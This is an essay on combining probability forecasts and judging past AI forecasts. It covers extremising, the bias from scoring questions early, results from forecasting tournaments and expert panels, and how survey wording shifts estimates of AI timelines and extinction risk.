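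The average loses information when experts know different things. Suppose an event has a 50% chance before anyone looks at the evidence, and three experts each arrive at 70%. If they have all read the same report, the combined probability should also be 70%, because the second and third opinions add nothing. If each has seen independent evidence, Bayes's rule multiplies the odds:

(0.7/0.3)<sup>3</sup> = 12.7, which is a probability of 93%.

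According to Ariely and colleagues, when judges' underlying confidence depends on independent information, the average of many judgments becomes an almost perfect guide to whether a claim is true. But the average also becomes less well calibrated, because a claim with an average only slightly above 50% may be almost certainly true. When judges share the same information, averaging mainly removes random error and does little to help distinguish true claims from false ones.

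Earlier data that Ariely and colleagues cite fit both predictions. In one study, where people were likely to have different information, their average estimates separated true claims from false ones better as the number of people rose from 1 to 21. In another, where people were likely to share information, averaging up to 60 people's estimates improved calibration but hardly affected how well they separated true claims from false ones. Ariely and colleagues found substantial improvement with two to six judges, so most of the benefit does not require a large panel.

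An analyst can correct an underconfident average by pushing it toward 0% or 100%, which forecasters call extremising. A common formula replaces the average *p* with

*p*<sup>*a*</sup> / (*p*<sup>*a*</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>*a*</sup>),

where *a* is a number greater than 1. In the example of the three experts, the right value of *a* is 3 if their evidence is independent and 1, meaning no change, if they share it. Real panels usually fall somewhere in between.

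In 2014, Jonathan Baron and colleagues gave a second reason for extremising. Random errors near the ends of the scale pull the average toward 50%. Taking the median avoids most of this problem, but it does not correct for experts having different evidence.

The experts' calibration also matters. If the three experts are overconfident and should each have said 60%, the combined probability with independent evidence is 77% instead of 93%, and the right value of *a* falls from 3 to about 1.4. If their evidence also overlaps, the plain average may already be too extreme.

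Extremising can push a forecast in the wrong direction when the event is rare. Suppose an event has a 10% chance before anyone looks at the evidence, and three experts with independent evidence each say 30%. All three have found reasons to think it more likely than usual, and Bayes's rule gives a combined probability of 86%. The formula with *a* = 3 would instead reduce the average from 30% to 7%. The correction should therefore start from the probability the experts held before they saw their separate evidence, which is often hard to establish for an event that has never happened.

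Analysts usually estimate *a* from earlier questions with known answers. Those questions are also a sample, and if they contain too many surprises, the estimate of *a* will be too low. An organiser with few resolved questions, or with experts who have all read the same material, has little basis for extremising and should probably leave the average as it is.

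## Which questions to ask about AI, and how past forecasts fared

Forecasts about world events are often well calibrated. *The knowability of the future* examined about a million settled contracts from four prediction markets and found that events happened about as often as the market prices implied. But *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) warns that pooling forecasts on different subjects can hide large differences in calibration between those subjects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) doubts that good calibration on short, well-specified questions carries over to forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, because people disagree about what would count.

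Forecasts about AI need their own track record, and that record depends on which questions people asked. Gigerenzer and colleagues could draw their questions from a complete list of large German cities, but no such list exists for AI.

### How a set of AI questions becomes unrepresentative

One way to choose questions is to collect famous predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades "the loudest public predictions about AI". By September 2026, five of its 11 predictions had been settled, and only one had come true, the prediction that an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. One of the failed predictions was that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Bold predictions attract more attention than cautious ones, so a collection of famous predictions will make AI forecasters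 look too optimistic even if most of them are not.

The yearly State of AI Report (2026) grades its own predictions. Of the 59 made from 2018 to 2024, 31 came true, 8 were partly right and 20 were wrong. Most were about unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. A hit rate of 53% might therefore be impressive, but without stated probabilities we can't tell whether the forecasters were overconfident.

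Organisers also look for questions whose answers seem uncertain, because people learn little from a result they already expect. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) reports the views of experts and superforecasters on a possible threefold acceleration in AI progress. Both groups agreed that they would learn little from seeing AI beat humans on RE-Bench, a test of day-long machine learning research tasks, because many already expected it by 2027.

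However, leaving out the predictable questions can make good forecasts look bad. Suppose forecasters give a 5% chance to each of 100 developments, and five of them happen. A question-writer who follows the field closely picks the 20 that look most likely, and four of the five are among them. Because 20% of the selected developments happen, the forecasters look much too sceptical. Yet 5% was right for the 100 as a whole, and the forecasters' only failure was not telling the likelier developments from the rest.

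Benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI models, pose a similar problem. People are most interested in a benchmark when models are just starting to make progress on it, because there is little to track when every model scores zero and little to forecast once models have nearly mastered it. Scores often rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the top, so benchmarks chosen at this early point will tend to improve faster than benchmarks in general. For example, the best score on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, was 2% in late 2024, and within weeks OpenAI reported about 25% for its new model o3.

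Choosing a benchmark because its scores have just jumped can lead people to forecast too much progress. Part of the jump may be a one-time gain that they expect to continue.

A fairer method is to write down the reference class first. An organiser could list every benchmark the leading AI companies reported in a given year, including those that models had nearly mastered and those on which they had made no progress. Random draws from the list would give a representative question set, provided the organiser also fixed the dates on which the questions would be settled. The results would apply only to benchmarks, so the organiser would need separate lists to learn about revenue, accidents or public opinion.

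The mix of subjects can change the overall result. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares events with *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that the group published in April 2025. Seven of the scenario's 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power. Averaged across all the predictions, AI had progressed at 75% of the scenario's pace, but the figure fell to about 65% when the group averaged within each category first, so that computing power counted only once.

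### The early-resolution trap

Even a representative set can give a misleading result if someone scores it too soon. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 AI milestones a 50% chance of happening within ten years. She is perfectly calibrated, and five milestones happen each year:

| Years since the forecast | Happened | Deadline passed without the event | Still open | Share of settled questions that happened |
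|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 90 | 100% |
| 5 | 25 | 0 | 75 | 100% |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% |

After two years, the only settled questions are about milestones that happened. Someone who scores those ten questions will conclude that the forecaster was far too sceptical, since she gave each milestone a 50% chance and all ten happened.

*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) used a simulated forecaster who knew the exact chance of each of 100,000 events to demonstrate the problem. The forecasts looked too low at every check until all the deadlines had passed. Lehmann then examined 2,018 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Only 35 had deadlines still in the future, including one about whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Adding those 35 raised the frequency of events, relative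 to the forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points. Metaculus corrects for this in its public track record.

The simplest remedy is to score only questions whose original deadlines have passed. A better one is to ask forecasters for a probability for each year. The forecaster in the example would have given each milestone a 10% chance of happening within two years, and 10 of the 100 did. This check works only if the scorer also counts the 90 that did not happen.

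The same problem affects forecasts of quantities that can only rise, such as the best score on a benchmark by the end of 2030. A forecast that is too low may be proven wrong by 2027, but one that is too high can't be proven wrong until the deadline. A list of forecasts that AI has already beaten will therefore contain only underestimates.

Early scoring can also be unfair to optimists. Someone who predicted human-level AI by 2025 can be proven wrong in 2026, while someone who predicted it by 2060 can't be proven wrong for decades. If most of the predictions that come due first are the boldest ones, their failures will be counted before any successes by more moderate optimists.

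### Shared error

Errors in AI forecasts also tend to be correlated. If progress is faster than people expect, for example, they may underestimate scores in mathematics, programming and computer use all at once.

AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) describes a survey that was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, during which OpenAI announced o3. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median FrontierMath forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, while the median made afterwards was about 10% above it. Hundreds of people had made much the same error, and the announcement reversed its direction.

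A series of surprises can show that the expected pace of progress was wrong. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher describes how two new models, Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2, were better than expected. This was only weak evidence that the expected pace was too slow, since some models are bound to be large improvements. But the next model, Opus 4.6, beat expectations again, even after the researcher had seen the first two. Anyone who had assumed the same pace would have forecast too low on many other questions.

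Asking more people does not solve this problem, because they have seen the same news. Adding benchmarks helps only to the extent that their scores rise for different reasons. An organiser learns more from forecasts made in different years.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They made and discussed their forecasts in four stages, and could earn rewards both for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

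By 2025, the answers to 38 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
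| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four results were better than the forecasters had expected, and the superforecasters were further off than the other forecasters. The Olympiad question is weaker evidence than the other three because it asked in which year AI would win gold, so it would presumably still be open if no system had succeeded. The other three are less affected by early resolution, because a benchmark has a best score whether progress was fast or slow.

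Shared error makes even those three scores hard to interpret. Suppose the percentages are the chances each group gave to a score at least as high as the actual one. Over many questions, a well-calibrated group's percentages would be spread evenly between 0% and 100%. If the three scores were independent, such a group's average would be 12% or lower, as the superforecasters' was, less than 1% of the time, and 30% or lower, as the experts' was, about 12% of the time. If all three scores depended on a single development, those chances would be 12% and 30%. The truth is probably in between, so the results are fairly good evidence that the superforecasters underestimated progress and weak evidence that the experts did.

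Participants expected far more progress on climate technology than occurred, so they did not underestimate technology in general. The median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

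Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own field were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of the educated public. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, assuming no change and assuming that the current trend would continue. According to the institute, the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would have done much worse on a set with more questions about AI benchmarks.

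The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat trend extrapolation. An organiser should therefore always compare experts' forecasts with a trend line, which takes almost no effort to draw.

Drawing a trend line still requires judgment about which past data to use. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Todd, who writes about AI, often forecast numbers halfway between the old trend and the new one. Progress stayed on the faster trend, so many of his forecasts were too low.

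### Forecasts for the end of 2025

The AI Digest survey avoided the early-resolution trap because its questions all had the same deadline, the end of 2025. It had 421 participants, mostly people who followed AI closely. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Question | Value when people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
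|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
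| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The starting values for the first, second and fifth benchmarks include o3, which some participants had not yet heard about when they answered.

These forecasters correctly expected fast progress. Their forecasts were nearly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Their largest error was underestimating revenue. The starting figure in the survey was out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that even the correct figure of $6.4 billion, tripled to match the fastest growth that many participants expected, would have given only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew almost fivefold. The participants also overestimated public concern about technology.

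The participants also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60%, 30% and 65% for the three categories that could be scored, and OpenAI raised its rating in all three. The participants may have underestimated the danger, but three ratings by one company are little evidence.

Some participants also gave 80% intervals. Averaged over the seven numerical questions, about 77% of the intervals contained the result, far better than in most of the laboratory studies described earlier. The rate ranged from 87% for SWE-bench Verified to 58% for revenue. However, the intervals were tested on only seven results, and the participants who chose to give them may have thought more carefully than the rest.

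Other forecasts for 2025 were similarly mixed. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her own forecasts were somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue. The *AI 2027* scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, when the best actual score was 74.5%. It also predicted $18 billion in revenue for OpenAI, slightly below the actual figure of about $20 billion.

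### The expert panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025. Each month the institute asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public for numerical forecasts about AI. It announced a panel of 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy. By asking the same people repeatedly, the institute can track how their views change and eventually check whose forecasts were right.

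Several of the panel's early forecasts proved too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey from November and December 2025 that included a question on the best score for the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

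That seems to be an error of about five years, but the test was very small. A reader pointed out that it had 15 problems and that the four leading models had each solved only one when the institute asked the question. GPT-5.2 solved five, so four more problems were enough to overtake the experts' forecast for 2030. Todd puts the best score by the end of 2025 higher, at 53%, which would be eight problems out of 15.

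In April and May 2026, the panel forecast how METR's time-horizon measure would change by the end of the year. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the longest software task a model can complete 80% of the time, measuring a task's length by how long human experts need for it. The longest horizon when the survey began was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median year-end forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

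Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared a wider range of forecasts with results in October 2026:

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

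Only the question about work tasks had reached its deadline. The other two results already showed that the forecasts were too low, but forecasts for the end of 2026 could not yet be shown to be too high. Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may be one that is. The panel also made forecasts about hiring, company valuations and data centres, many of which can't be checked for years.

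A revision in June 2026 also complicates the FrontierMath comparison. It dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). If many of these errors were in the official answers, no model could have scored 94% on the old version. But Todd's forecast was too low even without the revision, because the best score had already reached 40% by the end of 2025.

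The largest surprises were in mathematics. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. Todd had given this kind of result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

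The panel's experts had given a 60% chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The early solution should be compared with the probability they would have given for 2026. It does not show that 60% was too low, since they already thought the event more likely than not by 2040. Todd's 7% can be scored more directly because its deadline was close. It was a clear miss, but one miss is little evidence of poor calibration.

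Superforecasters also underestimated AI progress in their own speciality, forecasting. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions about future events. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), the median superforecaster on a panel expected AI to take the lead by 2028. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems had probably caught up.

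The panel estimated AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in 2025 and again nine months later, the average estimate rose by 0.20 points for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters. The superforecasters had started lower and raised their estimates more, which fits the idea that they had been too cautious.

### How much of the underestimation is real

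Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI progress over the 18 months before October 2026. Many of his examples are forecasts that AI exceeded before their deadlines, so they can't show how common underestimation was. A fair count for 2026 won't be possible until the end of the year, and it must include the forecasts that turned out too high.

Questions with fixed deadlines provide better evidence, and they suggest that some of the underestimation was real. The superforecasters of 2022 underestimated language models, and even enthusiastic forecasters expected only about half the revenue that AI companies were earning by the end of 2025. The recent misses in mathematics are also too large to blame entirely on early scoring. A FrontierMath score near three times Todd's forecast, with months still to go, would have been very surprising if scores had been equally likely to fall below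 or above the panel's expectations.

But the errors varied by forecaster and subject. People who followed AI closely were roughly right about benchmarks in 2025, while the *AI 2027* scenario predicted faster progress than occurred. According to Todd, the leaders of AI companies were the main group to expect too much, and only slightly. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output so far. The record therefore supports a narrower claim than Todd's: many forecasters, especially superforecasters, underestimated revenue growth and progress in mathematics and programming.

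Even these errors may have one main cause, since forecasters who expected progress to return to its slower pre-2024 pace would have been too low on all of these subjects. The record is therefore a poor basis for a general correction. Raising every forecast about AI would have improved the revenue estimates for 2025 but worsened the estimates of public concern. It could also overcorrect the forecasts of people who have already raised their expectations.

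Past forecasts are even less useful for judging estimates of long-term risk. In the 2022 tournament, the participants who made the most accurate short-term forecasts did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100 than the others. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 forecast AI research benchmarks about as well as those who expected it later. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%.

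## How wording changes estimates of AI timelines and risk

Nobody can yet check most estimates of when AI will match human workers or how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. These estimates come mainly from surveys, and the wording of a question can move the typical answer by decades. Researchers measure such effects by randomly assigning participants to groups and giving each group a different version of the question. Large random groups should hold similar beliefs, so a big difference between their answers must come from the wording.

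### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers in this way since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes its October 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered. One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the participants got fixed probabilities and estimated how many years it would take for the chance of reaching this point to be 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half got fixed years and estimated the chance of reaching it within 10, 20 and 50 years.

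Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers, then averaged the curves. The average reached 50% after 17 years in the fixed-probabilities version and after 34 years in the fixed-years version. They weighted the two versions equally to produce the headline forecast, a 50% chance by 2047. The headline date would have been about 2040 if they had used only the first version, or about 2057 if they had used only the second.

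*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which describes the first survey, reports the effect for every question about dates. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that in a 2019 survey, questions that fixed the probability gave timelines 57% shorter than questions that fixed the year. The wording was the only significant predictor of timeline length in an analysis that also included participants' demographic characteristics.

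The combined forecast moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, which is less than the 17-year gap between the versions. But AI Impacts used both versions in both years, so the wording can't explain that change. Surveys like these are therefore better for tracking changes in opinion than for establishing a date.

In an earlier version of the 2023 survey paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that nobody knows which wording produces more accurate estimates. The best evidence comes from forecasts on other topics. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) asked 1,147 people to predict quantities such as the dollar-rouble exchange rate. Some questions used five fixed probabilities, and others used fixed ranges, like the bins described earlier.

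In an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, people who forecast well when asked for values at fixed probabilities tended to do so again in a later survey, with a correlation of 0.58 between their two accuracy scores. The correlation was only 0.26 when the questions asked for the probabilities of fixed ranges. An organiser can therefore identify good forecasters more reliably with fixed probabilities, but the experiment doesn't show that this format produces more accurate answers, because each format had a different scoring rule. Some people also misunderstood the fixed-probability questions and gave values in an impossible order.

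Events since 2023 seem to favour the fixed-probability wording. That year's survey gave a combined forecast of a 50% chance that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics within 27 years, but OpenAI published its system's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, mentioned in the previous section, less than three years later. The fixed-probability answers were probably less wrong, since they usually gave earlier dates. But any wording that produces earlier dates will look better when progress is faster than almost everyone expected. A fair test would also need to include milestones that arrived late or not at all.

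The format can also affect how researchers should summarise the answers. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), 377 members of the public were given a fixed probability and predicted what year the public would give for AI having subjective experience. The median prediction was 2050, but the mean was 2118 because a few people gave extremely distant years. Percentages can't exceed 100, so comparing means would exaggerate the difference between the formats.

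### Tasks and occupations

Other participants in the AI Impacts surveys estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation, instead of every task, better and more cheaply than human workers. The dates with a 50% chance were:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The estimated date for occupations should therefore be about the same as the date for tasks or earlier, but in 2023 it was 69 years later.

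The change from "task" to "occupation" may not be the whole cause, because the two versions differed in other ways. Only the tasks version told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the occupations question, people had estimated when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers could be automated, and had named a job that they thought would be among the last. Thinking about jobs that are hard to automate may have made full automation seem more distant. Grace, Stewart and colleagues also suggest that "occupation" may make people think of physical work, or lead them to estimate when employers will adopt the machines rather than when automation will be feasible, as the question asked.

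Participants also estimated how much of the progress toward human-level performance in their own area had happened since they started working in it. Extending that pace into the future gave a median of 19 years, which is closer to the 24 years for every task than to the 93 for every occupation. This result only weakly supports the earlier date, because the method assumes a steady pace and each person considered only one area of AI.

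### Percentages and "1 in X"

The largest wording effect is on estimates of the risk of human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates alongside its 2022 tournament. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median chance of 5% that humanity would go extinct by 2100 and 2% that AI would be the cause.

In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the institute first listed ten events with known probabilities, ranging from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) through dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) to a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). People then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, the latter 600,000 times lower than before.

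The follow-up changed both the scale and the examples, so it can't show how much each contributed. Examples can act as anchors, numbers that pull people's answers toward them. Someone who has just read that the odds of death by lightning are 1 in 300,000, and who thinks extinction is less likely, will give odds lower than that. A percentage scale may instead raise estimates, because people usually answer in whole numbers from 0 to 100.

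*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends stating chances below 1% as frequencies, because percentages would need decimals. But it warns against comparing "1 in X" figures with different values of X, since readers may think 1 in 700 is a greater risk than 1 in 500. Stating every risk as a number out of the same total, such as 10 million, avoids that mistake. This advice is about how people read risks and may not apply equally to how they estimate them.

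AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods considers whether researchers who say 5% mean something far smaller. Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% but feels obliged to give a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many participants also gave 10% or more, which is hard to explain as rounding up from a tiny number. In 2023 the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome was 9%. Replacing every answer of 1% with a number near zero would have lowered that mean by less than one percentage point.

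Rounding matters more for people who think the risk is small. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause extinction by 2100. Rounding that estimate down would make it 0%, and rounding it up to 1% would multiply it by about 2.6.

A 50% answer can also be ambiguous, because some people say "fifty-fifty" to mean they have no idea. Suppose 70 out of 100 people believe a risk is 1%, and the other 30 have no idea and say 50%. The median is 1% but the mean is 15.7%. A mean far above the median may therefore come from people who have no idea, although a worried minority would produce the same pattern. The number people give when they have no idea depends on the question. AI Impacts asked participants to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, and someone with no idea might put 20% on each.

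The institute's comparison shows that the public's answers are unstable, but it can't show which scale is better because neither version of the extinction question has a known right answer. AI researchers may be less easily swayed because they are used to working with numbers, but that is a guess. When AI Impacts discussed the problem in 2025, it knew of only one observation of the effect. It also pointed out that researchers who had thought a lot about the social impact of advanced AI gave risk estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of researchers who had not. If reflection and familiarity with rare events usually led people to the tiny numbers, we would expect the first group's estimates to be lower.

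In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Morris (2023) says that people usually ignore very unlikely events but give them too much weight once someone draws attention to them. The institute proposed testing forecasters in simulated worlds where the true probabilities are known, and asking them whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one. The simulations could show which scale produces more accurate estimates, at least for simulated events.

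### Dates that assume the event will happen

In the Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 report, experts gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and superforecasters gave 2047. These dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. Both groups gave a median chance of 80% that it would, which leaves a 20% chance that it comes later or never.

To remove the assumption, multiply each conditional probability by 0.8. For the experts, this gives:

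| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The experts' figures therefore imply only a 40% overall chance of AGI by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. This is halfway between the conditional figures for 2050 and 2065, so the overall median is about 2057 or 2058. The superforecasters' figures also imply a 40% overall chance, but by 2047.

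The size of the shift depends on how likely people think the event is. With the same conditional dates, the overall median would have been about 2052 if the experts had given a 95% chance of AGI before 2100, and 2100 if they had given 50%.

This calculation is approximate because it combines medians from different questions. One expert may be nearly certain that AGI will arrive and expect it soon, while another may doubt that it will ever arrive but think that if it does arrive, it would have to come early. The institute could get a more accurate figure by calculating each expert's overall date and then taking the median.

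Conditions affect other estimates in the same way. The 2047 date from AI Impacts is conditional on science continuing without major disruption. If there were a 10% chance of a disruption that prevented human-level AI, the overall chance of reaching it by 2047 would be 45% instead of 50%. AI Impacts also asked people to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist when estimating the chances of good and bad outcomes. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that it will exist, and a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome if it does, is giving that outcome an overall chance of 4%.

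These conditions are reasonable, because a condition can make a question easier to answer by removing an uncertainty that the organiser doesn't care about. But anyone who repeats the date without the condition misreports the estimate.

### Definitions, time horizons and order

Surveys of what seems to be the same milestone often define it differently. The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote in the institute's report instead describes a system that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. AI Impacts includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. Its estimate of 2047 and the institute's estimate of 2050 therefore refer to different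 events, although the years are close.

Definitions can also change when people report the results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the AI Impacts tasks question as being about machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person. The definition participants read was much more demanding, and the weaker version makes the 69-year gap between the estimates for tasks and occupations seem less strange than it is.

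The institute also asked about future opinion, namely whether more than half of its panelists would agree that AGI exists. A forecaster may expect AGI in 2045 but think that the panel will argue for another five years about whether it exists. In an earlier survey, the institute had experts predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as a probability, then corrected the wording after readers objected. Someone who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose that scenario should answer 23%, even if she sees no chance that most of them will.

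AI Impacts tested the wording of its extinction question with three versions, which it assigned at random. All three concerned "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

| Version | Participants | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by future AI advances | 1,321 | 47% |
| Caused by human inability to control AI | 661 | 51% |
| Caused by future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 41% |

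Shortening the time horizon lowered the answers, as it should. The second version covers only some of the ways AI could cause the disaster, so its probability can't be higher than the first version's, yet slightly more people put it at 10% or more. That difference is small enough to be due to chance, but if it is real, naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine.

These results are much more stable than those from the institute's public survey. But the wording covers disempowerment as well as extinction. AI Impacts doesn't know how much probability participants meant to assign to each, and some mentioned other disasters in their written comments. The tournament's definition of extinction was far stricter, requiring the world's population to fall to about 5,000. The difference between the AI researchers' 5% and the superforecasters' 0.38% is therefore not purely a difference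 of opinion.

Asking about a longer period and a broader outcome can hide a disagreement. In 2023 the institute brought together people who were concerned about AI risk and people who were sceptical of it. Their estimates were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and also counted a major fall in population and very low well-being as harms. The concerned group gave a median of 40% and the sceptics 30%.

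The effect of question order is harder to establish. Considering specific jobs first may have changed people's answers about full automation, but AI Impacts did not run a version without those jobs. In 2023 it did test an extra example, about biased AI systems, in the definition of AI safety research that it showed to half of the participants. Their views on how much society should prioritise such research did not differ from those of the other half, so not every change of wording matters.

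### Who answers and who declines

Who answers a survey can distort its results, just as the choice of questions distorts quiz scores. About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who see little risk from AI may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently.

AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing the topic only as the future of AI progress, paying participants $50 and sending reminders. Of the people who started the survey, 95% finished it, so opinions about the extinction questions can't have made many people quit partway through, though they may have influenced who started.

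A modest difference in response rates could change the main result. In the survey, 58% of participants gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. If people with this view were about 1.4 times as likely to respond as everyone else, they would make up only half of the researchers contacted, and the true median could be below 5%. Response rates differed by this much between other groups. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that women took part at 66% of the overall rate and researchers with more than 1,000 citations at 69%.

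AI Impacts has a good reply to the suspicion that people worried about AI were overrepresented in the survey. Only about 10% of participants reported having thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought little or very little about these impacts gave a median risk of extinction or disempowerment of 5%, the same as the whole group.

This reply is weaker against the possibility that sceptics stayed away. AI Impacts estimates, from a handful of people who explained why they declined, that opinions might account for about 10% of refusals. If everyone who refused for that reason would have put the risk of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, and the other non-participants resembled the participants, 53% of all the researchers contacted would still give at least 5%. The median would fall below 5% only if such sceptics made up more than about 16% of non-participants.

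Some groups that responded less often would have moved the results in the opposite direction. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84% as likely as average to take part, but they expected human-level AI about 11 years sooner than others did and gave higher estimates of AI risk. Overall, the evidence makes a huge bias unlikely but doesn't rule out a moderate one.

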